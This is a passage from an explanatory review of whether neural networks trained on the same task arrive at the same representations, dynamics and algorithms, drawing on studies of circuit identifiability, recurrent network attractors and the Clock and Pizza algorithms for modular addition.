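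Noise in the input has no such effect. It passes through the combined matrix W₂W₁, which is the same in both networks, so both reproduce the noise in their output.

Braun and colleagues prove that, if the amount of noise in each layer is suitably scaled, only minimum representation-norm solutions minimize the expected error from noisy weights. Noise in the inputs favours least-squares solutions, whose hidden activity is still almost arbitrary. Performance on new data doesn't tie the representation to the task either. So learning the same task is not enough to explain why two networks, or a network and a brain, have similar representations that mirror the task. Something may also have favoured small weights or made robustness to noisy weights useful.

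Braun and colleagues simulated networks whose weights drifted at random among solutions and compared the networks' representations over time. Correlations between similarity matrices stayed constant for task-specific networks of the same class but fluctuated unpredictably for task-agnostic networks, even when the networks computed the same function. The researchers also tried predicting one network's hidden activity from weighted sums of another's, a method that neuroscientists often use. How well this worked depended more on the class of the solutions than on whether the networks computed the same function. A good fit between a model and a brain recording can therefore mislead unless one knows what constrained the representations in both the model and the brain.

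No one has a complete list of solutions for networks with non-linear units. But Braun and colleagues trained a ReLU network with 1,024 hidden units to classify handwritten digits, then changed its weights until its hidden activity resembled a picture of two elephants, without changing its answer to any training image. They also expanded trained ReLU networks by rescaling, by duplicating units and by adding units whose outgoing weights are zero. All three changes made the networks more sensitive to noise in the weights, though duplication did so less than the other two because the duplicated units' errors partly average out. The added units are harmless only while their outgoing weights are exactly zero.

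These results describe which solutions exist, but training might never reach most of them. The digit network started from small random weights and had a task-specific representation until the researchers altered it. Braun and colleagues note that this fits the view that ordinary training is inherently biased toward certain solutions.

### Does a single network have a single correct explanation?

Another way to compare two networks is to work out which algorithm each one runs and check whether the algorithms match. This is a task for mechanistic interpretability, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes as the study of a network's internal mechanisms in relation to its behaviour. But the comparison works only if the evidence points to only one algorithm for each network.

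*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) tests whether explanations of a network are identifiable, a term borrowed from statistics. An explanation is identifiable if it is the only one that meets fixed standards for validity. The tests use networks small enough to enumerate the candidate explanations. The main example has two hidden layers of three units each and computes XOR ("exclusive or"), which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1.

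XOR is a good test because there are several ways to compute it. One algorithm works out "A or B" and "not both A and B", and then checks that both are true. Another works out "A but not B" and "B but not A", and then checks whether either is true. The two algorithms always give the same final answer but compute different intermediate values.

Méloux and colleagues first looked for circuits, meaning subsets of a network's units and connections, that could compute XOR by themselves. They tested every possible circuit and found 85 that did so perfectly. They then tried to interpret each circuit by assigning a logical operation, such as "and" or "or", to each unit so that the unit's activity always matched the operation's result. On average, a circuit had 535.8 valid interpretations.

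They also worked in the other direction, starting from an algorithm and looking for it in the network with a test called an interchange intervention. For example, the algorithm that combines "A or B" with "not both" outputs 0 on the input (1, 1), because "A or B" is true and "not both" is false. Replacing the value of "not both" with its value for the input (1, 0), which is true, changes the output to 1. If some group of units in the network represents "not both", then copying those units' activity from a run on (1, 0) into a run on (1, 1) should also change the network's output to 1. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps after which the network's output matches the algorithm's.

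Méloux and colleagues tried two candidate algorithms on the XOR network. Both reached perfect accuracy, and together they fitted in 159 different placements. The circuit, its interpretation, the matching algorithm and the algorithm's location were therefore all non-unique. The 85 circuits, with an average of 535.8 interpretations each, and the 159 placements add up to about 45,700 explanations, most of which are incompatible with one another by the paper's definition.

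That definition is strict, since it treats the same algorithm in two different places as two incompatible explanations. A network might carry one value in two places, and then both descriptions would be partly right. It is harder to reconcile two different algorithms that both pass the test perfectly. Both may pass partly because XOR has only four distinct inputs, which leaves few opportunities for a wrong explanation to fail.

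Some further experiments by Méloux and colleagues fit that suggestion. When they trained one network to compute several logical functions at once, the number of explanations fell as the number of functions rose from one to four, but did not fall reliably after that. Widening each hidden layer from two units to five raised the median number of explanations from 38 to 910,000 when they started from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when they started from algorithms. Fewer than 2 per cent of the networks had exactly one placement of an algorithm, and none had exactly one interpretation of a circuit.

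They could not enumerate the circuits of a much larger network trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones, but they could for its last few layers, where they found 3,209 that worked. So if the whole network contains any working circuit, it contains at least 3,209.

### How could one narrow the explanations down?

Méloux and colleagues first ask whether an explanation of a network needs to be unique. If the goal is only to predict or control the network, any explanation that allows this may be enough. Comparing two networks requires more, because concluding that they run the same algorithm means little if several other algorithms also fit each one.

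When several explanations fit the same network, researchers could prefer the simplest, but in experiments by Méloux and colleagues simplicity did not single one out. It also seems arbitrary to reject an explanation because it involves one more unit than its rival. Researchers could instead require an explanation to account for all of a network's internal states and justify leaving out any part, or to pass several different kinds of test. Méloux and colleagues allow that even these standards may not be enough. Similarly, physicists have two formulations of classical mechanics, the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian, that posit different underlying quantities but make identical predictions.

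One must also choose how to translate a network's activity into the variables of an algorithm. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that, under fairly weak assumptions, any network matches any algorithm if the translation can be arbitrarily complicated. They demonstrated this with language models, which are networks trained to predict the next word or piece of a word, on the task of completing sentences like "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to" with the right name. Even models with random weights, which had learned nothing, matched an algorithm for this task perfectly when the translation was complicated enough, because a powerful translation can in effect do the computing itself.

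The problem doesn't arise if the translation must be linear, meaning that it uses only weighted sums. But Sutter and colleagues see no principled reason why a network should store everything linearly. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) cites small recurrent networks that store a sequence of symbols non-linearly, but notes that nobody has found a pretrained large language model that stores a variable of its algorithm that way. The complexity of the translation needed can also be informative. Sutter and colleagues found that simpler translations sufficed as training went on.

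Findings about random networks suggest that explanations of how a network works need careful testing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that researchers should treat an explanation as a statistical estimate and test it against specific alternatives. Its title refers to a brain-imaging study in which standard analyses found signs of social emotion in a dead fish. *Position* (2026) recommends that researchers state the assumptions behind their causal claims. For example, someone who identifies a circuit by changing a few components assumes that no other pathway contributes to the behaviour.

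### Do the same doubts apply to language models?

Researchers cannot list every circuit in a language model, so they use programs that search for one circuit at a time. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) ran such a program on five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The task was to continue a repeated sequence, for example by producing D after "A B C D … A B C". The researchers varied only how common the words were and extracted 75 circuits.

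The circuits for rare and common words contained different connections, but this did not establish that the models copy rare words by a different mechanism, because connections found only with rare words also helped with common ones. In every model except the smallest, the connections shared by most of the circuits recovered at least 99 per cent of a circuit's performance, and swapping internal activity between rare and common words did little harm. Makou and colleagues concluded that the circuit-finding program selects one of many interchangeable circuits, partly because a network has redundant routes and the program keeps only some of them.

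To check that their tests could detect a real difference, researchers trained small networks to follow one of two rules depending on a cue, either copying from the prompt or recalling a memorized answer. The tests detected the difference in six networks where the researchers had confirmed that the two rules used different components. The tests could still have missed very small effects, or specialization inside a component.

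Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, got a less reassuring result with GPT-2 small, an older language model, on the task with John and Mary. He varied seven choices an analyst has to make, such as how to disable a connection and how to score the outcome, using only options from published work. The median pair of circuits shared only 4 per cent of their connections. The two most common conclusions were that the behaviour depends mainly on the early layers (41 per cent) and that it depends mainly on the late ones (28 per cent). The circuits were not interchangeable either, scoring 0.015 on a measure of functional agreement where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

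These two studies are probably compatible. Makou and colleagues kept the method fixed and changed the inputs, whereas Mahale changed the method, including how large a circuit could be. Two analysts with different standards may find circuits that do different things in the same network with the same weights. Mahale's study covers one model and one task, and more than half of the combinations he tried yielded no usable circuit, so it doesn't show how large the problem is elsewhere.

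Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, took 12 neurons at a time and tested all 4,096 of their subsets. He asked three small language models two-step questions. One went from *The Lion King* to its main character, Simba, and then to the answer, Scar. He then replaced the activity of the 12 neurons with their activity when the model was asked only who the main character was. In 28 of 32 cases, the model came to prefer the intermediate answer, here Simba. In 17 of those 28, two subsets with no neurons in common could each produce the change. Such pairs were more common when the model had been less sure of its original answer, although Yavuz chose the confidence cutoff after seeing some of the results.

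Yavuz also found that setting neurons to zero can give a misleading picture of what they do. Zeroing 12 selected neurons reduced a model's preference for the correct capital city by 27 per cent, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. But giving the 12 neurons the values they had during questions about other capitals changed almost nothing. The model needed their roughly constant signal, but they apparently carried no information about the particular country.

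### Comparing algorithms without naming them

It may be possible to tell whether two networks share an algorithm without first working out what it is. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) make variants of each network by altering only components that play no part in the task, so the variants should still run the original algorithm. They then check how often the representations of two variants of one network resemble each other more than they resemble those of the other network. The two networks score 1 if this happens only half the time, as it would by chance, and 0 if it always happens.

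The first test used networks whose algorithms were already known. The task was to decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each of the numbers from 1 to 10. There were six algorithms for it, with 100 networks built for each. Four of the algorithms sort the list first, and two look for duplicates by counting. Pairs of networks with the same algorithm scored high, pairs with different sorting algorithms averaged 0.43, and pairs of one sorting and one counting network averaged 0.01. So the score also reflected how closely the algorithms were related.

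On the task with John and Mary, comparisons between GPT-2 and Pythia models averaged 0.13, while comparisons within the two families averaged 0.73 and 0.92. This agrees with earlier studies that found one circuit in GPT-2 small and medium and a different one in Pythia models of all sizes. A few pairs across the families scored higher than expected, and Sun and Toneva don't know why.

Their method still requires knowing which components are irrelevant to the task. For the language models, they took this from the earlier circuit studies, so any error in those circuits carries over. They also compare representations by how well a linear transformation turns one into the other, which would count the plain and stretched networks as the same. That is reasonable for comparing algorithms, but it misses the difference that makes one of these networks nearly three times as sensitive to errors in its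 weights.

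## Do recurrent networks trained on one task arrive at the same dynamics?

In a recurrent network, the hidden units feed back into one another, so activity keeps changing after an input has ended. Two such networks can give the same answer at the end of a trial even if their activity took quite different routes. Researchers compare such networks by their dynamics, the rules for how activity changes from one moment to the next.

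### Fixed points, line attractors and limit cycles

The state of a recurrent network is the list of its hidden units' activities, h. A standard network updates its state at each time step by

h_t = tanh(W_h h_{t−1} + W_x x_t + b),

where x is the input, W_h holds the weights among the hidden units, W_x holds the input weights, and b is a constant. The function tanh is an S-shaped curve that keeps every activity between −1 and 1.

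A recurrent network can consist of a single unit that feeds back to itself with a weight of 2, so that its activity at step t is h_t = tanh(2h_{t−1} + x_t), where x_t is the input. Without input, the network has three fixed points, which are values the update leaves unchanged: 0, about 0.96 and about −0.96. The one at 0 is unstable, because a small deviation from it roughly doubles at each step. The other two are stable, because a small deviation shrinks to about a sixth of its size at each step. The unit can therefore store one bit. If its activity is −0.96 and it receives a single input of 3, the activity goes to 0.80, then 0.92, then 0.95, and settles at 0.96 until another strong input arrives.

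In larger networks, a fixed point can be a saddle, meaning that it is stable in some directions and unstable in others. A mountain pass is similar, since it is the lowest point along the ridge and the highest point on the road across it.

A line attractor is a continuous row of fixed points. A unit that follows the rule h_t = h_{t−1} + x_t has one, because any value it holds stays the same without input, so it can keep a running total of its inputs. The feedback weight has to be exactly 1. With a weight of 0.9, only 35 per cent of the total would be left after ten steps. Trained networks usually approximate a line attractor with a row of points where activity changes very slowly. A limit cycle is a closed loop that nearby activity settles onto, which produces a steady rhythm.

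### Two surveys with different answers

In *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks* (2019), Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues trained 2,880 networks on each of three tasks. The networks covered all 96 combinations of four architectures, two types of unit, three sizes and four strengths of a penalty on large weights, with 30 seeds for each combination.

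One task was the three-channel version of the memory task described earlier, known as the flip-flop, with pulses of +1 or −1 as the signals. The last pulses on the three channels can form eight combinations, and the networks stored each combination as a stable fixed point, with the eight points arranged like the corners of a cube. When a pulse arrived, saddles between the corners steered activity from one corner to another. To compare networks regardless of the cube's exact shape, the researchers started each network just beside each of its fixed points 100 times and recorded where the activity went. The resulting maps were very similar across architectures.

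The geometry of the activity varied much more, depending on the architecture and the type of unit. The researchers measured it by using weighted sums to align the main activity patterns of two networks, as in the comparison of monkeys' brains. On a task where a cue indicates which of two noisy signals to add up, a trained and an untrained network could score as more alike than two trained networks with different types of unit. A high score is therefore poor evidence that two networks compute the same thing.

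The maps also did not agree completely. Maheswaranathan and colleagues could compare only networks with the same number of fixed points, so they left out those with an unusual number. These made up less than 10 per cent of the population but were presumably among the most different. On the adding task, all the architectures had approximate line attractors, but the simplest architecture added up its input along a single direction of activity, while more elaborate ones spread the total over many directions.

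Two years later, Elia Turner, Kabir Dabholkar and Omri Barak reported much more variety in *Charting and navigating the space of solutions for recurrent neural networks*. Their simplest network had two units and four weights. Its activity started at (1, 0) and had to be at (0, 1) after ten units of time. Training from 10,000 sets of random starting weights produced several kinds of solution. In one, activity settled at a stable fixed point near the target. In another, it entered a limit cycle that passed near the target. In a third, it grew briefly, passed through the target at the right time and then died away. Some solutions formed a continuous surface in the space of weights, while others lay in separate regions, so the starting weights largely determined which kind a network reached.

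Turner and colleagues then trained 400 networks of 20 to 50 units on each of three larger tasks. In one, the network receives two pulses, Ready and Set, between 20 and 50 steps apart, and must produce a third, Go, the same number of steps after Set. Some networks used one region of activity to measure the interval and another to reproduce it. Others used a single path of activity for both and produced Go at the end of it. In these networks, the Set pulse moved activity to the point on the path that was the right number of steps from the end. If Set came too late, such a network could reach the end and produce Go without it. Four types of solution accounted for 93 per cent of the 400 networks. Changing the architecture changed how common each type was, and the most common type in one architecture did not occur in any of the 400 standard networks.

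The two surveys conflict less than they seem to. When Turner and colleagues tried the adding task from 2019, they too found much less variety, with differences of degree rather than kind. They conjectured that the 2019 tasks constrain the networks more because the output must be right at every moment, whereas their own tasks require an informative output only at the end.

The answer probably also depends on how precisely the task specifies the output. In *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks*, Yutaka Yamaguti and Shota Nakamura trained 20 networks of 100 units to switch between four rhythms on command. They scored the output over several seconds at a time, but only by how much of its power lay in the right frequency band. In every run, a distinct group of units produced the slowest rhythm. The way the three faster rhythms shared units varied from run to run,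 as did the mechanism for switching between a given pair of rhythms.

### Measuring variation at three levels

Huang and colleagues asked what makes trained networks more or less alike. They trained 3,400 networks on four tasks:

- the flip-flop task
- delayed discrimination, where the network compares the sizes of two pulses separated by a delay
- sine wave generation, where the network produces a wave of a requested frequency
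- path integration, where the network tracks a position from speed and direction

As described earlier, the basic condition for each task had 50 networks of 128 units.

They measured variation in behaviour as the standard deviation of the networks' errors on the longer trials mentioned earlier (in delayed discrimination, only the delay was longer). This measure is coarse because networks that fail equally badly count as alike even if they make different mistakes. To compare two networks' recurrent weights, they first matched the numbering of the units, then took the square root of the sum of the squared differences between the weights.

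For the dynamics, they used a method called Dynamical Similarity Analysis (DSA). It first describes each network's activity over time with a longer list of numbers, chosen so that a simple linear rule can approximate complicated motion. It then finds the matrix A that best predicts each state from the one before it. Finally, it compares the matrices of two networks, X and Y:

distance = min over C of ‖A_X − C A_Y C⁻¹‖.

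C can be any rotation or reflection, and the bars stand for the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Minimizing over C removes differences that come only from the choice of axes.

Suppose network X keeps 90 per cent of its activity from step to step in one direction and 50 per cent in another, so A_X = diag(0.9, 0.5). If network Y has A_Y = diag(0.5, 0.9), a reflection swaps the two directions and the distance between X and Y is zero. If a third network, Z, has A_Z = diag(0.9, 0.9), no rotation or reflection reduces its distance from X, which is 0.4. This distance reflects a real difference in dynamics, because activity in one direction decays much faster in X than in Z.

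Huang and colleagues averaged this distance over all pairs of networks (1,225 pairs for 50 networks). The scale of the distance depends on the method's settings, so they kept those settings fixed within each task.

### What makes trained networks more alike

Huang and colleagues varied task difficulty, the strength of feature learning (explained below), network size and the penalties on the network's weights. The table shows how increasing each of these affected the networks.

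| What increased | Dynamics | Weights | Behaviour on longer trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difficulty of the task | More alike | Less alike | More alike |
| Strength of feature learning | More alike | Less alike | Less alike |
| Size of the network | More alike | More alike | More alike |
| Penalties on the structure of the weights | More alike | More alike | More alike |

They made tasks harder in three ways. First, they added channels. A flip-flop with three channels has eight combinations to store, while one with 32 channels has about 4.3 billion. A network with only 128 units to store them presumably has little room for activity that the task doesn't require. Second, they lengthened the delay in delayed discrimination. Third, they required networks to report the size of the difference between the two pulses as well as its sign, which added line attractors to the networks' dynamics.

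Feature learning helps explain why harder tasks made the weights less alike. A network can sometimes solve an easy task through lazy learning, in which it learns little more than how to combine the random responses it starts with. In feature learning, training changes the hidden responses, and the weights move further from their starting values. Huang and colleagues found more feature learning on harder tasks. Because each network starts with different random weights, networks that move further can also end up further apart.

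To test whether feature learning was a cause, Huang and colleagues used a version of the networks in which one setting controls the strength of feature learning. Stronger feature learning made the dynamics more alike and the weights less alike, as harder tasks had done. But it also made behaviour on longer trials more variable, which they attribute partly to overfitting, where a network fits its training data so closely that it does worse on other data. So networks with similar dynamics on familiar inputs can still behave differently on unfamiliar ones.

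The results for weights need some caution, because doubling every weight in two networks doubles the distance between them without changing their pattern of agreement. If harder tasks lead to larger weights, some of the extra distance may reflect the size of the weights rather than a greater variety of solutions.

Larger networks normally learn more lazily, which can make their dynamics less alike, so Huang and colleagues held the strength of feature learning constant while varying network size. Larger networks were then more alike at all three levels. The trend also held in a finer series of sizes, from 32 to 512 units, on the flip-flop task.

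They also tried two penalties on the weights. One adds the absolute values of the weights to the loss, which pushes many weights to zero. The other favours low-rank weight matrices, which can be built from a few simple patterns. Both penalties remove features that the task does not need.

Huang and colleagues also compared the geometry of the networks' activity, using the alignment method from the 2019 survey. The four factors did not all constrain this geometry in the same way as they constrained the dynamics.

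### Do harder tasks leave fewer solutions?

Rosa Cao and Daniel Yamins proposed the contravariance principle in 2024. It holds that for networks of a given size, a harder task has fewer solutions, so any two solutions are more likely to be alike. They reason that each extra demand rules out some candidates. For example, if the 6x machine must also output 2x as the value between its multipliers, only weights of 2 and 3 remain. The principle would help explain why networks trained on difficult tasks often resemble brains. But Turner and colleagues had pointed out that a complex task might also allow more algorithms, so the principle needs testing.

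In *Contravariance Theory*, Yamins and Nayebi (2026) proved a version of the principle for layered networks. They measure how hard a task is for a layer by m, the smallest number of units whose non-linear response the network must use to reach a given error. Suppose a linear transformation (plus a constant) converts one network's activity exactly into another's, both in this layer and in the next. Then, under some further conditions, at least a fraction m/d of the first network's units in a layer of d units have individual counterparts in the second, up to a rescaling. For example, if the task needs the non-linear response of 90 of the layer's 100 units, at least 90 of the 100 have counterparts. A second theorem shows that for minimal networks on hard enough tasks, a linear match in the last layer implies a linear match in all the earlier ones.

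These theorems do not apply directly to the networks of Huang and colleagues, which are recurrent and were not required to be minimal. Still, Huang and colleagues present their results as empirical support for the principle. The results support it for dynamics and for behaviour on longer trials but count against it for weights, so the principle cannot hold at every level of description. These findings are compatible because a task can rule out most kinds of dynamics while very different weights can produce the kind that remains.

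A more basic limit to the evidence is that training may favour some solutions over others. Huang and colleagues found that larger networks end up more alike. Yet a larger network has at least as many solutions as a smaller one, since any solution for the smaller network also works in the larger one if the extra units have outgoing weights of zero. The greater similarity must therefore come from how training selects among solutions.

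### Do other solutions exist that training does not find?

One way to find out is to make training avoid the usual solution. Qian and Pehlevan (2025), in *Discovering Alternative Solutions Beyond the Simplicity Bias in Recurrent Neural Networks*, first trained a reference network in the ordinary way. They then trained a second network to minimize

task error + λS,

where S measures how well weighted sums of the second network's activity can predict the activity of the reference network. The constant λ sets the strength of the penalty. They could repeat the procedure by training a third network that was penalized for similarity to both of the others.

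Two details of S make the penalty work as intended. S leaves out the part of the activity that drives the output, because any two networks that give the right output must share that part. Qian and Pehlevan also chose to measure how well the reference network's activity can be read out of the new network's. If S measured the reverse, a network could lower its score by running the old solution in some of its units and filling the rest with irrelevant activity. That would not lower S as they defined it, because the old solution could still be read out of the new network.

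They applied the method to three tasks, training two penalized networks on each, and compared these with 40 networks trained in the ordinary way. On the adding task, all 40 ordinary networks used two line attractors, one for each signal they might have to add up. The first penalized network oscillated instead, and it was much easier to tell which signal it was adding up from the shape of its activity's path than from the activity's location. On the flip-flop task, the first penalized network had no stable fixed points for any of the eight combinations, and the second had fixed points at the corners of the cube, but they were unstable. The third task was to remember an angle. Ordinary networks held it at a fixed position on a ring of steady states, while in the first penalized network the pattern representing the angle rotated during the delay.

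So these tasks do not require the attractors that ordinary training almost always produces. But the penalized networks usually performed somewhat worse under the training conditions, and their flip-flop outputs had small but visible flaws. A strict enough error limit would exclude some of them from the solution space. A few, however, did better under difficult conditions. In the angle task, the first penalized network clearly outperformed the ordinary ones when the input was noisy and it had to remember the angle for most of the trial. It did much worse when the memory demand was low.

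Animals may also use solutions that ordinary training misses. Qian and Pehlevan note that, in the study of rats that ignored distractions in different ways, a large population of trained networks covered only one small part of the range of solutions compatible with the rats' brain activity.

### Two ways to hold a number in memory

A task simple enough to analyse mathematically shows how the choice between solutions can depend on what one minimizes. In *Efficiency and robustness partition the solution space for memory in recurrent networks* (2026), the same two researchers studied a network that receives a pulse of size z and must output z after a delay τ. Its output at all other times is free. The network is linear, and its activity x and output y follow

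dx/dt = −x + Wx + bu(t), y = c·x,

where u is the input, b and c are the input and output weights, and W holds the recurrent weights. The term −x makes every unit's activity fade unless other terms sustain it.

The simplest solution uses one unit that feeds back to itself with a weight α. Its activity shrinks by a factor of e^(−(1−α)τ) during the delay, so the input weight must be e^((1−α)τ) to compensate. With a delay of 10 and α = 0.9, the input weight is about 2.7, and the two squared weights sum to about 8.2. As α approaches 1, the activity stops fading, the input weight falls to 1 and the sum falls to 2. Qian and Pehlevan proved that for delays of 1 or more, keeping the weights small always favours this solution, in which a single persistent pattern of activity holds the number. They also showed that ordinary training from small starting weights reaches a similar solution.

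This solution is wasteful if activity uses a lot of energy, as it does in a brain, because the unit stays active throughout the delay and long afterwards. A chain of units can do the task with much less activity. A small signal enters the chain, grows as it passes from unit to unit, reaches the output at the right moment and then dies away. Qian and Pehlevan call this transient amplification.

In a simplified example with discrete time steps, each unit in a chain of five passes three times its activity to the next unit and then goes silent. To output 1 at the fifth step, the chain starts at 1/81 and goes through 1/27, 1/9 and 1/3. The squares of the five activities add up to about 1.12. A persistent unit that stays at 1 for the same five steps has a total of 5 and is still active afterwards. But the chain needs four weights of 3 between its units, and their squares add up to 36, compared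 with 2 for the persistent unit.

In the continuous version, the total squared activity for a pulse of size 1 is at least τ/N, where τ is the delay and N is the number of units. A suitable chain comes within a factor of about π of this limit. With 100 units and a delay of 10, the chain's total is about 0.3, while the minimum for a single persistent pattern is about 27. When Qian and Pehlevan applied both penalties, the best networks lay between the two extremes and used more directions as the penalty on activity increased.

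The chain is more sensitive to noise than the persistent unit. Suppose that each unit's activity is off by an independent random amount with variance s² at each of the five moments. In the persistent unit, these errors add up to a variance of 5s². In the chain, each later unit triples the error it receives, so the variance is (1 + 9 + 81 + 729 + 6,561)s² = 7,381s². With s = 0.01, the typical error in the output is about 0.02 for the persistent unit and 0.86 for the chain, which is almost as large as the number the chain has to store.

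Every linear solution faces this trade-off. In the chain, activity at the second moment is 1/27, and the output changes by 27 times any change made to it. These two numbers multiply to 1, as they must at every moment, since together they have to produce an output of 1. Halving the activity therefore means doubling the sensitivity to errors. For the continuous network, Qian and Pehlevan derived the bound

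(total squared activity) × (total squared sensitivity) ≥ τ².

By contrast, in Braun and colleagues' two-layer networks, robustness to noisy weights favoured small hidden activity as well as small output weights. Which solutions are robust thus depends on whether noise passes through the same connections repeatedly.

The pattern was similar in non-linear networks that had to remember either +1 or −1. When training prioritized small weights, it produced separate stable fixed points for the two values. When training put enough emphasis on low activity, those fixed points disappeared, and activity followed a timed path that peaked when the network had to answer. The exact bound no longer applied, but networks with less activity were still more sensitive to noise.

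Researchers who studied only the strongest activity in recordings of the chain would miss the part with the most influence on its output. Nearly 90 per cent of the chain's total squared activity is in the last unit, at the fifth moment, but the output is most sensitive to the first unit, whose activity is tiny. Something similar seems to happen in a region of the mouse's motor cortex, where weak patterns of activity have a surprisingly strong influence on the animal's choice in a task where it has to remember whether to respond left or right.

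Qian and Pehlevan trained networks to reproduce one summary of the mouse recordings, the choice-related activity, up to just after the signal to respond, then tested how well the networks predicted the activity that followed. Networks that strongly favoured small weights held their activity too long, and those that strongly favoured low activity lost it too quickly. Networks with an intermediate preference for low activity, trained with noise, matched the mice most closely. In these networks, as in the mice, a push along a weak pattern could reverse the choice.

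## Do networks that learn the same arithmetic learn the same algorithm?

Researchers have argued most about whether trained networks share an algorithm using the example of addition modulo n. It works like adding hours on a clock. The numbers run from 0 to n − 1, and a sum that reaches n starts again from 0, so 10 + 3 = 1 (mod 12). There are only n² inputs, each with one right answer, and mathematicians have long known several ways to find it.

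A network for this task usually first turns each number into an embedding, a list of values that training adjusts. It then uses the two embeddings to compute a score for every possible answer c, and outputs the answer with the highest score.

In many trained networks, the embeddings place the numbers around a circle. Number t lies at the point (cos wt, sin wt), where w = 2πk/n and n is the modulus. The whole number k, called the frequency, sets the size of the step from one number to the next. With n = 12 and k = 1, each step is 30°. Number 10 then lies 300° anticlockwise from the right, at (0.5, −0.87), and 3 lies at 90°, at (0, 1). Other frequencies can work too. With k = 5, each step is 150°, so 10 lies at 60° and 3 at 90°. These angles add up to 150°, the position of 1, which is 10 + 3 modulo 12.

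### The Clock and the Pizza

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, found that small versions of the transformer, the type of network behind most language models, turn addition into rotation around a circle. They checked this by removing parts of the computation. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, named this algorithm the Clock and described a second one, the Pizza.

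The Clock adds 10 and 3 in three steps:

1. It places the numbers on the circle, at 300° and 90°.
2. It adds the angles, which gives 390°, or 30°. The network has coordinates and not angles, so it uses the identities cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B and sin(A + B) = cos A sin B + sin A cos B. Here the results are 0.87 and 0.5, and the point (0.87, 0.5) lies at 30°.
3. It scores each possible answer by how close its place on the circle is to that point.

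The score for answer c is

cos(w(a + b − c)).

The right answer, 1, scores 1. Its neighbours, 0 and 2, score 0.87, and 7, on the far side of the circle, scores −1.

The Pizza algorithm starts from the same circle but averages the two points instead of adding their angles. The average of (0.5, −0.87) and (0, 1) is about (0.25, 0.07), a vector of length 0.26 at an angle of 15°. The answer corresponds to twice that angle, 30°. The angle has to be doubled because the midpoint of two points on a circle lies either at half the sum of their angles or directly opposite. Here the angles sum to 390°, half of which is 195°, and the midpoint lies opposite, at 15°, but both 195° and 15° double to 30°.

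A layer of ReLUs can approximate the doubling, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t, and two ReLUs can compute an absolute value. For a midpoint (x, y), one version computes |x| − |y| and (|x + y| − |x − y|)/√2. For the midpoint of 10 and 3, these are about 0.18 and 0.09, which give a vector at 27°, and the nearest number on the circle is still 1. Zhong and colleagues saw similar but more complicated circuits in trained networks.

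The Pizza's score for answer c is

|cos(w(a − b)/2)| cos(w(a + b − c)).

The extra factor is the length of the midpoint vector. For 10 + 3 it is 0.26, so the right answer scores only about 0.03 higher than its neighbours, compared with 0.13 for the Clock. For opposite points such as 10 and 4, the midpoint is the centre of the circle and every answer scores zero. The points for 11 and 5 have the same midpoint, but 10 + 4 = 2 and 11 + 5 = 4 (mod 12), so no later step could distinguish the two sums.

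### What decides between them

The Clock has to multiply coordinates of one number by coordinates of the other, while the Pizza needs only averages and absolute values. This suggests that a network's architecture could favour one of them. A transformer's attention step combines its inputs using weights that depend on those inputs, which gives the network a way to multiply. Zhong and colleagues therefore compared two transformers trained on addition modulo 59. Model B had ordinary attention. Model A had constant attention weights, so it could only add the embeddings before passing them to its ReLUs.

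Gradient symmetry, one of two measures used to tell the algorithms apart, compares how a score responds to small changes in the first and second numbers' embeddings. The Pizza uses only the average of the two embeddings, so changing either one has the same effect. In the Clock, the score for 10 + 3 = 1 rises fastest when the point for 10 moves in the 300° direction and the point for 3 moves in the 90° direction. Gradient symmetry was 99.37 per cent in Model A and 33.36 per cent in Model B.

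The second measure, distance irrelevance, uses the right answer's score for every pair of inputs. It divides the typical spread of these scores among pairs with the same difference a − b by their spread among all pairs. The result is near 0 if the score depends only on the difference, as in the Pizza, and higher if the difference matters little. It was 0.17 in Model A and 0.85 in Model B. When Zhong and colleagues removed all but one of Model A's circles, the Pizza formula accounted for about 99 per cent of the variation in its scores, and the Clock formula for about 75 per cent.

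With a single circle, Model A was only 32.8 per cent accurate, partly because it had trouble with nearly opposite points. Three circles with different frequencies raised its accuracy to 91.4 per cent, since a pair that is nearly opposite on one circle is usually not on another. Model A had also learned a companion for each of the three circles, with steps twice as large. For example, with 12 numbers, 10 and 4 are opposite each other on a circle with 30° steps, but both lie at 240° on its companion, which has 60° steps. The direction opposite 240° is 60°, which is the position of the right answer, 2, on the original circle. With all six circles, Model A got every sum right.

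Zhong and colleagues then trained many transformers with attention at different strengths between constant and ordinary. As attention strength increased across networks, the learned algorithm changed fairly sharply from the Pizza to the Clock. In wider networks, the change happened at a higher attention strength, perhaps because extra width helps the ReLU layers more than it helps attention. Some networks near the boundary may have used the Clock on some circles and the Pizza on others.

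The two algorithms did not account for all the networks. Only about 34 per cent of the successful one-layer transformers passed a strict test for circular embeddings, and only 6 to 12 per cent of the deeper ones did. In others, the numbers were arranged along a line or a looping three-dimensional curve, which Zhong and colleagues left to analyse later.

Muşat (2024), in *Clustering and Alignment*, studied even smaller networks, which added modulo 17 and had only two values in each embedding. Many of them arranged the numbers in a grid, so that pairs with the same sum tended to land in the same places. He trained 100 networks at each of four strengths of weight decay, a penalty that shrinks the weights. At most 18 of the 100 networks at each strength formed circles, and none did without the penalty. But these results are better evidence of which solutions training reaches than of which solutions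 are possible, since even the networks with circles got only 60 to 77 per cent of new sums right on average.

### From rotations to cosets

The discovery of the Pizza counted against the universality hypothesis, the idea that networks trained on similar tasks form similar internal structures. Researchers were also testing that hypothesis across different tasks, using mathematical groups. A group is a set of elements with a rule for combining any two of them into a third, where one element changes nothing and every element has an inverse that undoes it. The numbers modulo 12 form a group under addition. The ways of rearranging a hand of cards also form a group, because doing one rearrangement after another produces another rearrangement.

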